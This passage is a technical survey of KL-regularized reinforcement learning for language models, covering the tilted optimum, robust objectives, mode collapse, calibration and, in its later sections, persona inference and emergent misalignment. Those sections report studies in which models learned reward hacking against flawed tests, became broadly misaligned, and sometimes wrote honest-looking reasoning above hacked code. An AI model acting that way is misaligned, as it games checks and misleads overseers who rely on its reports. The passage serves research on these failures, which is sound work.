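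In the three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C and δ = 3, standard DRO divides its probability evenly between B and C. The regret rule gives C 83% and B 17%. Neither uses the reference model. If the proxy overrates C by the full 3 points, the average true reward is 0.50 for the DRO model and 0.17 for the regret model. If the proxy is right, the averages are 2.00 and 2.67. The regret rule risks a lower reward in the worst case to limit how much reward it misses in other cases. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule never gets less true reward than DRO when the proxy ranks the answers correctly. That condition fails when the proxy overrates a bad answer.

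They tested the methods on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. A larger reward model served as the gold standard and agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. The comparison includes GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Each row gives the improvement over the starting model at the point where the gold score was highest.

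| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret rule | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Standard DRO did worst of these, and both ensembles fell below plain PPO. These are peak scores, which favor plain PPO by assuming that training stops at the best moment. Coste and colleagues mostly compared final scores, after the policy had had time to over-optimize a single reward model, so the results need not conflict. Pessimism helps more when a developer cannot tell when to stop, as is usual without a gold model.

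The regret rule's lead also depends on how it is implemented. A simpler version, which applied its correction to one sampled answer at a time, scored 1.17, slightly less than PPO. Wang and colleagues set the initial budget and tuned other settings using the gold model, which a developer would have to replace with human judgements.

Their training objective has no KL penalty, but KL divergence comes back in the choice of δ. The best-performing version lets the adversary's budget grow as the model moves away from the reference model. They justify this with the dual form of the Gibbs identity, which bounds the proxy's average error on the new model's answers by

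[KL(π, π0) + log E_π0[exp(λh)]] / λ,

where h(y) is the absolute error on answer y and λ is any positive number. The KL term can be estimated from samples. The other term depends on the proxy's errors over the reference model's answers, including rare ones, and Wang and colleagues treat it as an unknown constant.

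## Whether trained models match the predicted distribution

Both readings describe the exact optimum, π*. A real training run takes a limited number of noisy steps and uses one network for every prompt, so it may not reach π*. If a trained model's outputs have lost variety, π* itself may be narrow, the network may be unable to represent π*, or training may have failed to reach it. In the first case, the theory is right and the developer chose a poor objective. In the other two, neither reading describes the trained model.

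### What the optimum predicts

Z cancels when one answer's tilted probability is divided by another's, which leaves

log [π*(y1)/π*(y2)] = log [π0(y1)/π0(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)]/β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw several predictions from this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One is that equally rewarded answers keep the same probability ratio they had under the reference model, at every β. If the reference model writes one correct proof four times as often as another, so does π*.

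A rarer answer with a higher reward becomes more likely than a more common one once β falls below the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. In the three-answer example, C becomes more likely than B when β falls below about 0.59. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 10^43.

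The variety of answers at each β can therefore be calculated, and it does not always fall as β shrinks. In the example, entropy, the usual measure of spread, is 0.65 nats for the reference model, 0.97 at β = 1, 0.91 at β = 0.5 and 0.06 at β = 0.25. It rises at first because training raises the probability of answers that the reference model seldom gave, then drops once C dominates.

Finally, any answer with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under π*. This is hard to test, since a language model gives every token some probability. Every answer that π0 can produce also keeps some probability under π*, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in a weak sense, because the remaining probability can be too small to add noticeable variety. At β = 0.25, answer A keeps a probability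 of about 0.0004.

GX-Chen and colleagues first checked the formula on a toy model with 100 possible outputs and a separate adjustable score for each. The model started from a uniform distribution and trained for 3,000 steps. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, and the higher-reward group was rarer in the reference. The formula predicts that the preference switches from the more common group to the higher-reward one as β falls below about 0.132, and the trained model's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. When the rewards were equal, the trained model never preferred the rarer group. Training can evidently find π* when the model can represent any distribution and the run is long enough.

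### One or two

The same researchers then asked a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer. In most of them that answer was 1, which was already more likely under the base model.

GX-Chen and colleagues think such collapse naturally results from solving the problem correctly. Their formula supports this where rewards differ, but the one-or-two test fits it less well. Both answers earn the same reward, so π* keeps the base model's odds between them at every β. A run that settled on 2 cannot have reached the target, because 1 is more common there, and one that settled on 1 matches the target only if the base model hardly ever answered 2.

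One likely reason is that these outcomes have nearly the same objective value. If the reference model gives two correct answers equally often, dropping one of them lowers the objective by β log 2. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, that is about 0.0007 at β = 0.001 and 0.02 at β = 0.03.

Ordinary gradient steps also favour whichever correct answer is already more common. In a model with one score per answer, gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score at the rate π(y)[r(y) − E_π[r]], so the score of the more common of two correct answers rises faster. Suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 40% and 10% and a wrong one at 50%. By the time it reaches 99% accuracy, the split between the correct answers has gone from 80:20 to about 97:3. The KL penalty would eventually restore the 80:20 split, but very slowly if β is small.

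*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This removes the common answer's advantage, and the model then tends to give answers in proportion to their rewards.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead identifies the direction of the divergence as the cause. KL(π, π*), which KL-regularized training minimizes, penalizes a model only mildly for leaving out an answer that is likely under π*, whereas KL(π*, π) penalizes such omissions heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters mainly when the model cannot represent the target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks can only cover one peak or spread over both, but a flexible model can match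 both peaks under either divergence.

A language model is flexible on any one prompt but may not be flexible on all prompts together. Wang and colleagues point out that the same parameters shape its responses to many prompts, so a gradient update has to compromise between them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions a language model can represent. Even a network that could represent π* may not reach it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) observes that as β shrinks, the reward term dominates the gradient, so the model's outputs can lose variety during training even when the target distribution is diverse.

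GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. Their method, MARA, picks a threshold for a good answer and adjusts the reward of every answer above it so that π* gives them all the same probability. If z is a common good answer, another good answer y gets the reward r(z) + β log[π0(z)/π0(y)]. In the one-or-two test, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. This is good evidence that the target has some influence on the trained model even at small β, because the adjustment is then only a small fraction of a point unless the base model's odds are extreme.

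Collapse was much milder on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts. The model averaged 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 after training with two versions of MARA. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the standard methods caused no clear loss on this measure, although the answers became somewhat more similar in meaning.

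### How much reward a given divergence buys

A more direct test compares the reward a model earns with the most that any model could earn at the same divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the gain in expected reward at the optimum:

E_π*[r] − E_π0[r] = β [KL(π*, π0) + KL(π0, π*)].

This follows from the balance condition, by which r(y) equals β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] plus a constant. Subtracting the average of r under π0 from its average under π* gives the formula. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.30 and 0.20, and the average reward rises by 0.50, from 0.32 to 0.82.

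Researchers can estimate the gain and the divergence without any training by drawing answers from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). In tests on a safety task and on summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling came close to the estimated limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it.

This is strong evidence that common training methods miss π*, with some qualifications. Reweighting n samples cannot show a divergence above log n, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, so the method covers only moderate departures from the reference model. The PPO and GRPO points are checkpoints, some from the middle of a run. Best-of-n sampling treats each prompt separately, whereas training a network involves tradeoffs between prompts, so the shortfall reflects the limits of both the network and the training.

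Earlier work had already improved on standard RLHF. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) spread the reward over individual tokens and earned more reward at almost every divergence. It also found that standard RLHF moved too far from the reference model and then came part of the way back. By contrast, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found almost the same trade-off between reward and divergence for PPO and a quite different algorithm, though both could still fall short of the optimum.

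The same caution applies to Fan's experiments on Qwen3-4B, which compared the directions in which different methods changed the network's last two layers. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the sampled answers stayed close to the reference model, PPO and GRPO had a similarity of 1.000 for all three random seeds. When they did not, the similarity fell to between 0.107 and 0.358. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, which has the same target π*, had a similarity to GRPO of only 0.1 to 0.2 even when the answers stayed close to the reference model.

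PPO and GRPO use similar formulas and the same reward for each answer, so their agreement is unsurprising. Their disagreement in the harder case shows that the choice of algorithm and samples can matter as much as the shared objective. Fan measured update directions rather than final answer probabilities, so the experiment does not show which method, if any, would have reached π*.

Fan also gives an example of training with almost no learning signal. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and the model's reasoning mode on, the checker could read only 0.6% of answers, and in 99.2% of prompt groups every answer got the same reward. Turning reasoning off and allowing 2,048 tokens reduced that share to 60.2%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves in general that when rewards barely vary among a model's own answers, the gradient of the KL-regularized objective almost vanishes, so training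 stalls however far the model is from π*.

### Strategy collapse in reasoning models

Reasoning models usually train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy in long runs of such training can improve for a while and then suddenly drop. This happened with the algorithms GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and also when GRPO was combined with a KL penalty or a related penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

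Huang and colleagues trace the failure to a loss of strategies. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. In tests on mathematics problems, these groups largely matched the methods a person would recognize as distinct. They prove that, under assumptions about step sizes and solution lengths, training concentrates on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay accurate, so its accuracy must eventually fall.

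Another of their theorems shows that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the runner-up's by enough relative to β, the penalized optimum gives almost all its probability to the best strategy. The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward. If that reward were the strategy's success rate, then at β = 0.01 a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time would be about 22,000 times as likely as one that succeeds 50% of the time and was equally common before fine-tuning.

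The exact optimum of J behaves differently when the reward is pass/fail, because it reweights individual answers and raises correct ones by the same factor whichever strategy produced them. However small β is, the 60% strategy ends with no more than about 55% of the probability, and the other keeps the rest. The exact optimum also answers correctly at least as often as the reference model on every problem. The training dynamics and the shared network are therefore the likely causes of the loss of strategies and the fall in accuracy, since reaching π* can't produce either.

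Mesh Learning, the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, supports this diagnosis. It prompts the model with four strategies for each problem and penalizes the model if correct solutions from one strategy gain probability, relative to the reference model, faster than those from another. Under π*, the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, so the method pushes training towards a property that the KL objective should already have produced.

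On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 13.3% before training, 43.3% after GRPO with or without a KL penalty, and 56.7% after Mesh Learning. Adding only the strategy prompts to the standard methods made little difference. Mesh Learning's gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 13.3% on the same problems, compared with 10.0% for the best standard method.

### Solutions the reference model rarely finds

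Researchers often measure a model's range by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model fails a problem in all 128 attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate on that problem is below about 2.3%. A trained model that solves the problem may therefore not have learned anything entirely new.

The tilted distribution can have a much higher success rate than the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.1, π* solves it 69% of the time. This would probably look like a new ability to anyone who took 128 samples before training, although the tilt only made an existing solution more common.

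Finding that solution is much harder than representing it. If a training run samples 16 answers per prompt, a one-in-10,000 solution has a 0.16% chance of appearing in any given group, and training cannot reinforce a solution that is never sampled. In practice, the number of samples limits the model long before the support of π0 does. Training in stages can help, because training on easier problems may raise the chance of solving harder ones.

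Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Huang and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues in which success on a single attempt rose while pass@k fell at large k. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues, who attribute this narrowing partly to interference, where learning one problem harms performance on others. π* never lowers the success rate on any problem, so it cannot lower pass@k. These losses are further evidence that training departs from the optimum, and the interference suggests that sharing one network across problems is one cause.

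### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. KL-regularized training can make a calibrated model miscalibrated even when it reaches its exact optimum, although Korbak and colleagues list measuring uncertainty as a benefit of treating a language model as a distribution.

When 70% of a large set of yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes" and the model cannot tell the questions apart, a calibrated reference model says "yes" 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The optimal fine-tuned model says "yes" 78% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, though it knows no more about any question than the reference model does. Someone who believed that each answer had a 70% chance of being "yes" would have no reason to change that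 belief. The fine-tuned model could still state its confidence accurately in words, but its answer probabilities would no longer measure its uncertainty.

*MaD-RL* (2026) tries to fix this by rewarding the model for matching a target distribution. It samples many answers and sets the reward from the difference between how often each one appears and its target frequency. The reward for an answer therefore changes as the model changes, unlike the fixed r(y) in J. The method only works when the right distribution is known, as with a fair coin, and for ordinary questions it rarely is.

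### The square root of the divergence

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues listed this among the facts that the Bayesian reading did not yet explain.

Bai and colleagues offered an explanation that requires neither the Bayesian nor the worst-case reading. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the model matches the reference model, so a small change of size δ increases the divergence in proportion to δ², while the reward rises in proportion to δ. Almost any smooth path away from the reference model would start this way. They inferred that most RLHF training stays within the range where this approximation holds. A divergence of 10 nats is not small in total, but spread over hundreds of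 tokens it can mean a small change at each one.

They also guessed that the relation might be an upper limit on reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved this for rewards whose distribution under the reference model has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The dual identity of Donsker and Varadhan gives, for any λ > 0 and any model π,

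λ (E_π[r] − E_π0[r]) ≤ KL(π, π0) + λ²σ²/2,

where σ² is the variance of a Gaussian that bounds the tails. Choosing the best λ gives

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π, π0)).

With σ = 1 and a divergence of 10 nats, no training method can raise the average reward by more than about 4.5. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot change the square-root limit, which depends only on the tails of the reward.

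The square-root law is compatible with the exact formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues say disproves it. If rewards under π0 are exactly Gaussian, tilting shifts their mean by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the optimum lies on the square-root curve at every β. With other reward distributions, the optimum departs from the curve. In the three-answer example, the small-change formula predicts gains of 0.41 at β = 1 and 1.11 at β = 0.5, but the actual gains are 0.50 and 1.75 because the reference model has a rare answer with a very high reward.

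The regularity now has a reasonable explanation, but it does little to support either reading. Bai and colleagues plotted successive points in a training run, not the optima for different values of β, and reward in an inefficient run can also rise with the square root of the KL divergence, with a gentler slope. The curve describes only the proxy reward, so it doesn't show whether the true reward rises too.

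### The case for a trust region

On the trust-region view, the penalty limits how far training moves the model and needs no deeper justification. This view fits how developers often set β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they commonly adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their style tasks. The developer chooses the distance, and β is whatever value produces it. This practice is odd on the Bayesian reading, because someone weighing evidence would not keep changing its strength until the conclusion was a chosen distance from the prior. It would be just as odd on the worst-case reading for an adversary's limits to change from one training step to the next.

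The mathematics also supports the view. Mroueh shows that maximizing reward subject to a fixed limit on the divergence leads to the same tilted distribution, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit. This derivation of π* does not refer to evidence or an opponent. Runs that miss π* don't contradict the view, because it holds only that the model has not moved too far from the reference model.

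Early stopping can have much the same effect as a penalty. Suppose each training step maximizes reward minus b times the divergence from the previous step's model, with no penalty for distance from the original. Then n exact steps give the tilted distribution for β = b/n, just as two rounds of fine-tuning on the same reward act like one round at half the β. For example, twenty steps at b = 20 give the same model as full training at β = 1. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this path, as the drift from 80:20 to 97:3 shows, so a run stopped early may have the right divergence but the wrong distribution.

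Some developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale training, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The recipe still limits individual updates, and it avoids the errors of a learned reward model by giving 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty does little harm, since adding one to GRPO did not prevent collapse and left the AIME scores of both Qwen models unchanged.

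These successes depend heavily on the reward. A correctness check can still reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but it is much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. The trust-region view also explains less than the other readings, because it gives no reason for the penalty to be a KL divergence or for the trained model to match any particular distribution within the permitted distance.

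### What remains when β is zero

For a pass/fail reward, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model conditioned on a pass as β shrinks towards zero. But at β = 0, every model that always passes has the same score, including one that always gives the same correct answer. The Bayesian reading can describe the conditioned model as a posterior, but the objective doesn't favor it over other models that always pass. The Bayesian reading can also treat an early-stopped run as a posterior if its steps follow the path of tilted distributions, but this counts the same evidence many times.

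At β = 0, the robust set in the worst-case reading shrinks to rewards that are at least as high as the proxy on every answer the reference model can give. The adversary can no longer choose a lower reward for those answers, so training offers no protection against a proxy that is too high. However, the guarantee from Brekelmans and colleagues covers every model, so a developer can still measure the divergence after training, pick any positive β and calculate the corresponding guarantee.

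Suppose training without a penalty produced the earlier model that answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Its average proxy reward is 2.5 and its divergence is 3.20 nats, so its guarantee is 2.5 − 3.20 = −0.70 over the robust set for β = 1 and 2.5 − 0.25 × 3.20 = 1.70 over the smaller set for β = 0.25. Both guarantees are valid even though the model never came near π*, but neither is the best available for its set.

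The trust-region view can still rely on limits on individual updates and on the decision to stop training. But many small updates can add up to a large change, so limiting each one does not limit the total. A developer who drops the penalty has to measure the divergence from π0 directly to know how far the model has moved.

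## Whether fine-tuning updates beliefs about hidden traits

The tilted distribution π* describes how a model should answer the prompts in its training set, but the Bayesian reading's strongest prediction is about other prompts. On this view, a pretrained model can write as many kinds of author or character, and reward shifts weight among them. If high scores on one task suggest a certain kind of author, the trained model should write like that author on every subject, including those that never came up in training.

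### A mixture of characters

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor that infers hidden facts about the world, such as who wrote a text and why, and uses them to predict the next words. New text in the prompt changes the probabilities the model assigns to these facts. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of conditioning the model, though they are unsure how well this describes RLHF.

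Suppose the hidden fact is which character k is writing. Let w_k be the probability that the reference model writes as k, and p_k(y) the probability that k gives answer y. Then

π0(y) = Σ_k w_k p_k(y).

Let Z_k = Σ_y p_k(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the normalizing constant for character k alone. Multiplying π0 by exp(r/β) and dividing by Z gives

π*(y) = Σ_k [w_k Z_k / Z] × [p_k(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_k].

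The right-hand bracket is character k's tilted distribution, and the left-hand bracket is its new weight, which is proportional to its old weight times its own Z. *R²A* (2026) writes a model's behaviour in a similar form, as selecting a persona and then realizing it, and notes that the network need not contain separate modules for the two steps.

In an example with two characters, A and B, the reference model writes as B 5% of the time and as A otherwise. The reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. B gives an acceptable answer with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.6. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the probability of an acceptable answer by exp(2) ≈ 7.39 before normalization, so Z_B = 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 ≈ 6.75 and Z_A = 0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4 ≈ 4.83. The odds of B against A rise by a factor of Z_B/Z_A ≈ 1.40, which raises B's weight from 5% to about 7%.

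A smaller β makes little difference to B's weight, because the factor cannot exceed 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which would put B at 7.3%. Most of the extra reward comes from changes within each character, since A's success rate rises from 60% to 92%. A model can become much better at a task while remaining almost entirely A.

Now suppose a single character answers ten such prompts. The factors multiply, so the odds of B rise by a factor of 1.40^10 ≈ 28, and B's weight reaches about 60%.

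The training objective J implies only the 7%. It treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own penalty and optimum, and the reference model can write as a different character in each conversation. J would imply 60% if all ten questions came in one conversation with one total reward. J has no target for prompts outside the training set. The claim that evidence accumulates across prompts and carries over to new ones is an added hypothesis about how neural networks generalize.

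The hypothesis matters in practice. If B answers some unrelated question harmfully 20% of the time and A never does, the reference model answers it harmfully 1% of the time. If the character is shared across prompts, training on ten prompts raises that rate to 12%.

### Characters that earn the same reward

Two characters that earn the same rewards have the same Z, so training leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both a very helpful AI and one that is pretending to be helpful. If the reference model gives the helpful AI ten times the weight of the pretender, so does π*, at every β and after any number of prompts on which the two behave alike. To change this ratio, a developer would need prompts on which the two score differently, or a reference model that gave the pretender less weight to begin with.

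A model's inferences also depend on its prior knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little prior knowledge about him, it might infer that he wanted to be near family. If its prior knowledge included that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

Some evidence suggests that traits from pretraining survive into the finished assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models learned a written constitution for an assistant during pretraining. Even when the researchers removed every example citing certain articles from the post-training data, the finished assistant still cited those articles. A comparison model without the special pretraining never did. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a network's internal activity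 corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding these early directions to the finished model's activity still changes its behaviour. Both results suggest that post-training draws on characters the model already had, but neither paper measures whether the characters' weights change in proportion to Z.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence for a shared character is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When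 the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain such results by asking what sort of character would give a given answer to a prompt. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, so training on that code should give more weight to malicious or careless characters.

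Betley and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. This resembles ordinary Bayesian updating more closely than training with a reward does, because each example is an observation and p_k(y) is its likelihood. But supervised training involves no reward and no β, so their results can support the idea of a shared character without supporting the Bayesian reading of KL-regularized training.

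Taken literally, the idea also predicts too large a shift toward B. If each of 6,000 examples favoured B as strongly as a prompt in the example above, A's weight would be almost zero. Misaligned answers on only 6% or 20% of questions would then mean either that even the bad character usually behaves well or that a network updates much less on repeated evidence than Bayes' rule requires.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment. In the supervised experiments, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions per subject. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. In the reinforcement learning experiments, an automated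 grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four domains. Misalignment increased during training, and the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward conveys much less information than a full example answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, which responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, controlled misalignment most strongly. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change was also easy to undo, as further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score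 of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

Such quick recovery is hard to explain as literal Bayesian updating, since 120 good examples should not outweigh 6,000 bad ones unless recent examples count for much more. It fits better with the idea that training moves the model back and forth along a direction it already had.

Nadaf tested the idea of a shared character more directly, again with supervised training, on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical responses, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its internal activity gave a small set of "persona" directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated domains. Removing these directions throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random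 directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains and found more broad misalignment than the mixture of domains alone could explain. A Bayesian would expect this, because bad advice in four domains is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice in one.

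Other results from the same study are less favourable to the inference account. Removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not distinguish learning the task from inferring a character. The strongest version of the account predicts directions along which the model can change character with almost no effect on its original loss, and Nadaf found none. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This reverses the contrast that made the original experiment suggestive, though the rates are low.

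The form of the training data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that supervised training on human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. One explanation is that a document is evidence about its author, while an answer in a dialogue is evidence about the assistant. But the synthetic text may also differ in style or consistency, which could affect training for other reasons.

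### Changing what the training implies

If bad behaviour spreads because of what it suggests about the assistant, a change in context should stop the spread. Inoculation prompting changes the context by adding an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. In the two-character example, suppose A, once told that the behaviour is acceptable, also earns the reward with probability 0.9. Then Z_A equals Z_B, and B stays at 5% however many prompts there are. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting instead of bullying.

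Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the prediction by training Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by reward hacking, which here meant exploiting flaws in the tests. It learned to hack nearly every time and became more misaligned in unrelated situations, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for a financial violation. With a prompt stating that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

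They then tried to change the model's beliefs before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and rated its own hacked answers more highly. The models became more misaligned than those trained without the documents, with scores for individual runs ranging from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. On the belief-updating account, they should have become less misaligned, because the documents should have made hacking weaker evidence of bad character.

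This is the clearest evidence so far against treating a model's stated beliefs as the prior that governs its training. Documents could create a new association, however. After a different set linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, learning to hack made the model give more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that the first set was too small to override an old link between hacking and bad character, and may have strengthened it. A defender of the belief-updating account can likewise say that the real prior never changed, but unless that prior can be measured before training, the account can fit any result.

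### Reinforcement learning with and without the penalty

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) varied the KL penalty coefficient, β. They tried to reproduce a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that models become broadly misaligned when they learn reward hacking. They trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems with three available hacks, and set β to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, with some runs at 0.1.

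Models learned to hack in most runs, but misalignment was inconsistent. For Olmo-32B with one style of hint about the hacks, the average misalignment rate was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. For Olmo-7B, it was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. Inoculation prompts gave no clear benefit at β = 0.02, and models trained with them had the highest rates on two of the evaluations.

The penalty may also have hidden some of the effect. In several runs with the penalty, the model's written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but its final code was a hack. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized these hacks, which would make them weaker evidence about its character. They add that misaligned models are harder to detect when they do not reason openly about their goals.

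In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with no KL penalty and a wider variety of hacks. Both models learned to hack and also did so on some unfamiliar programming tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. Yet neither model showed an increase in broad misalignment. Supervised training on bad examples did make both models misaligned, so they were capable of it.

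Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke the effect by telling the model that hacking was strictly forbidden and a clear sign of a misaligned system. Rewards fell briefly, then recovered as the model went back to hacking, but it showed no broader misbehaviour. Hacking in defiance of such an instruction ought to be strong evidence of bad character, so this result counts heavily against a general rule that reward shifts weight among characters. They attribute the result to the models learning a set of tricks. The tilted distribution allows for this, because A's score can improve greatly without weight shifting to B.

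### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow training makes a model forget its earlier safety training. In support of this, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) note that harmless training data can also cause some misalignment, though much less. But Wang and colleagues found strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation.

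Kaczér and colleagues also describe an explanation by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment requires a smaller change to a network's weights than misalignment confined to one subject, and is more stable. Training may therefore reach the general solution first. This explanation doesn't require the network to infer anything about an author, but a shared character could be why the general change is small. Nadaf's accumulation account goes further and treats the breadth as a by-product of some of the changes that help with the narrow task, which also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

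*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning degrades the characters themselves. When models answered questionnaires in various roles, their portrayals were coarser and less distinct after such fine-tuning. A mixture with fixed components cannot represent this damage, because only its weights change. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be, or whether that character explains all of the model's behaviour.

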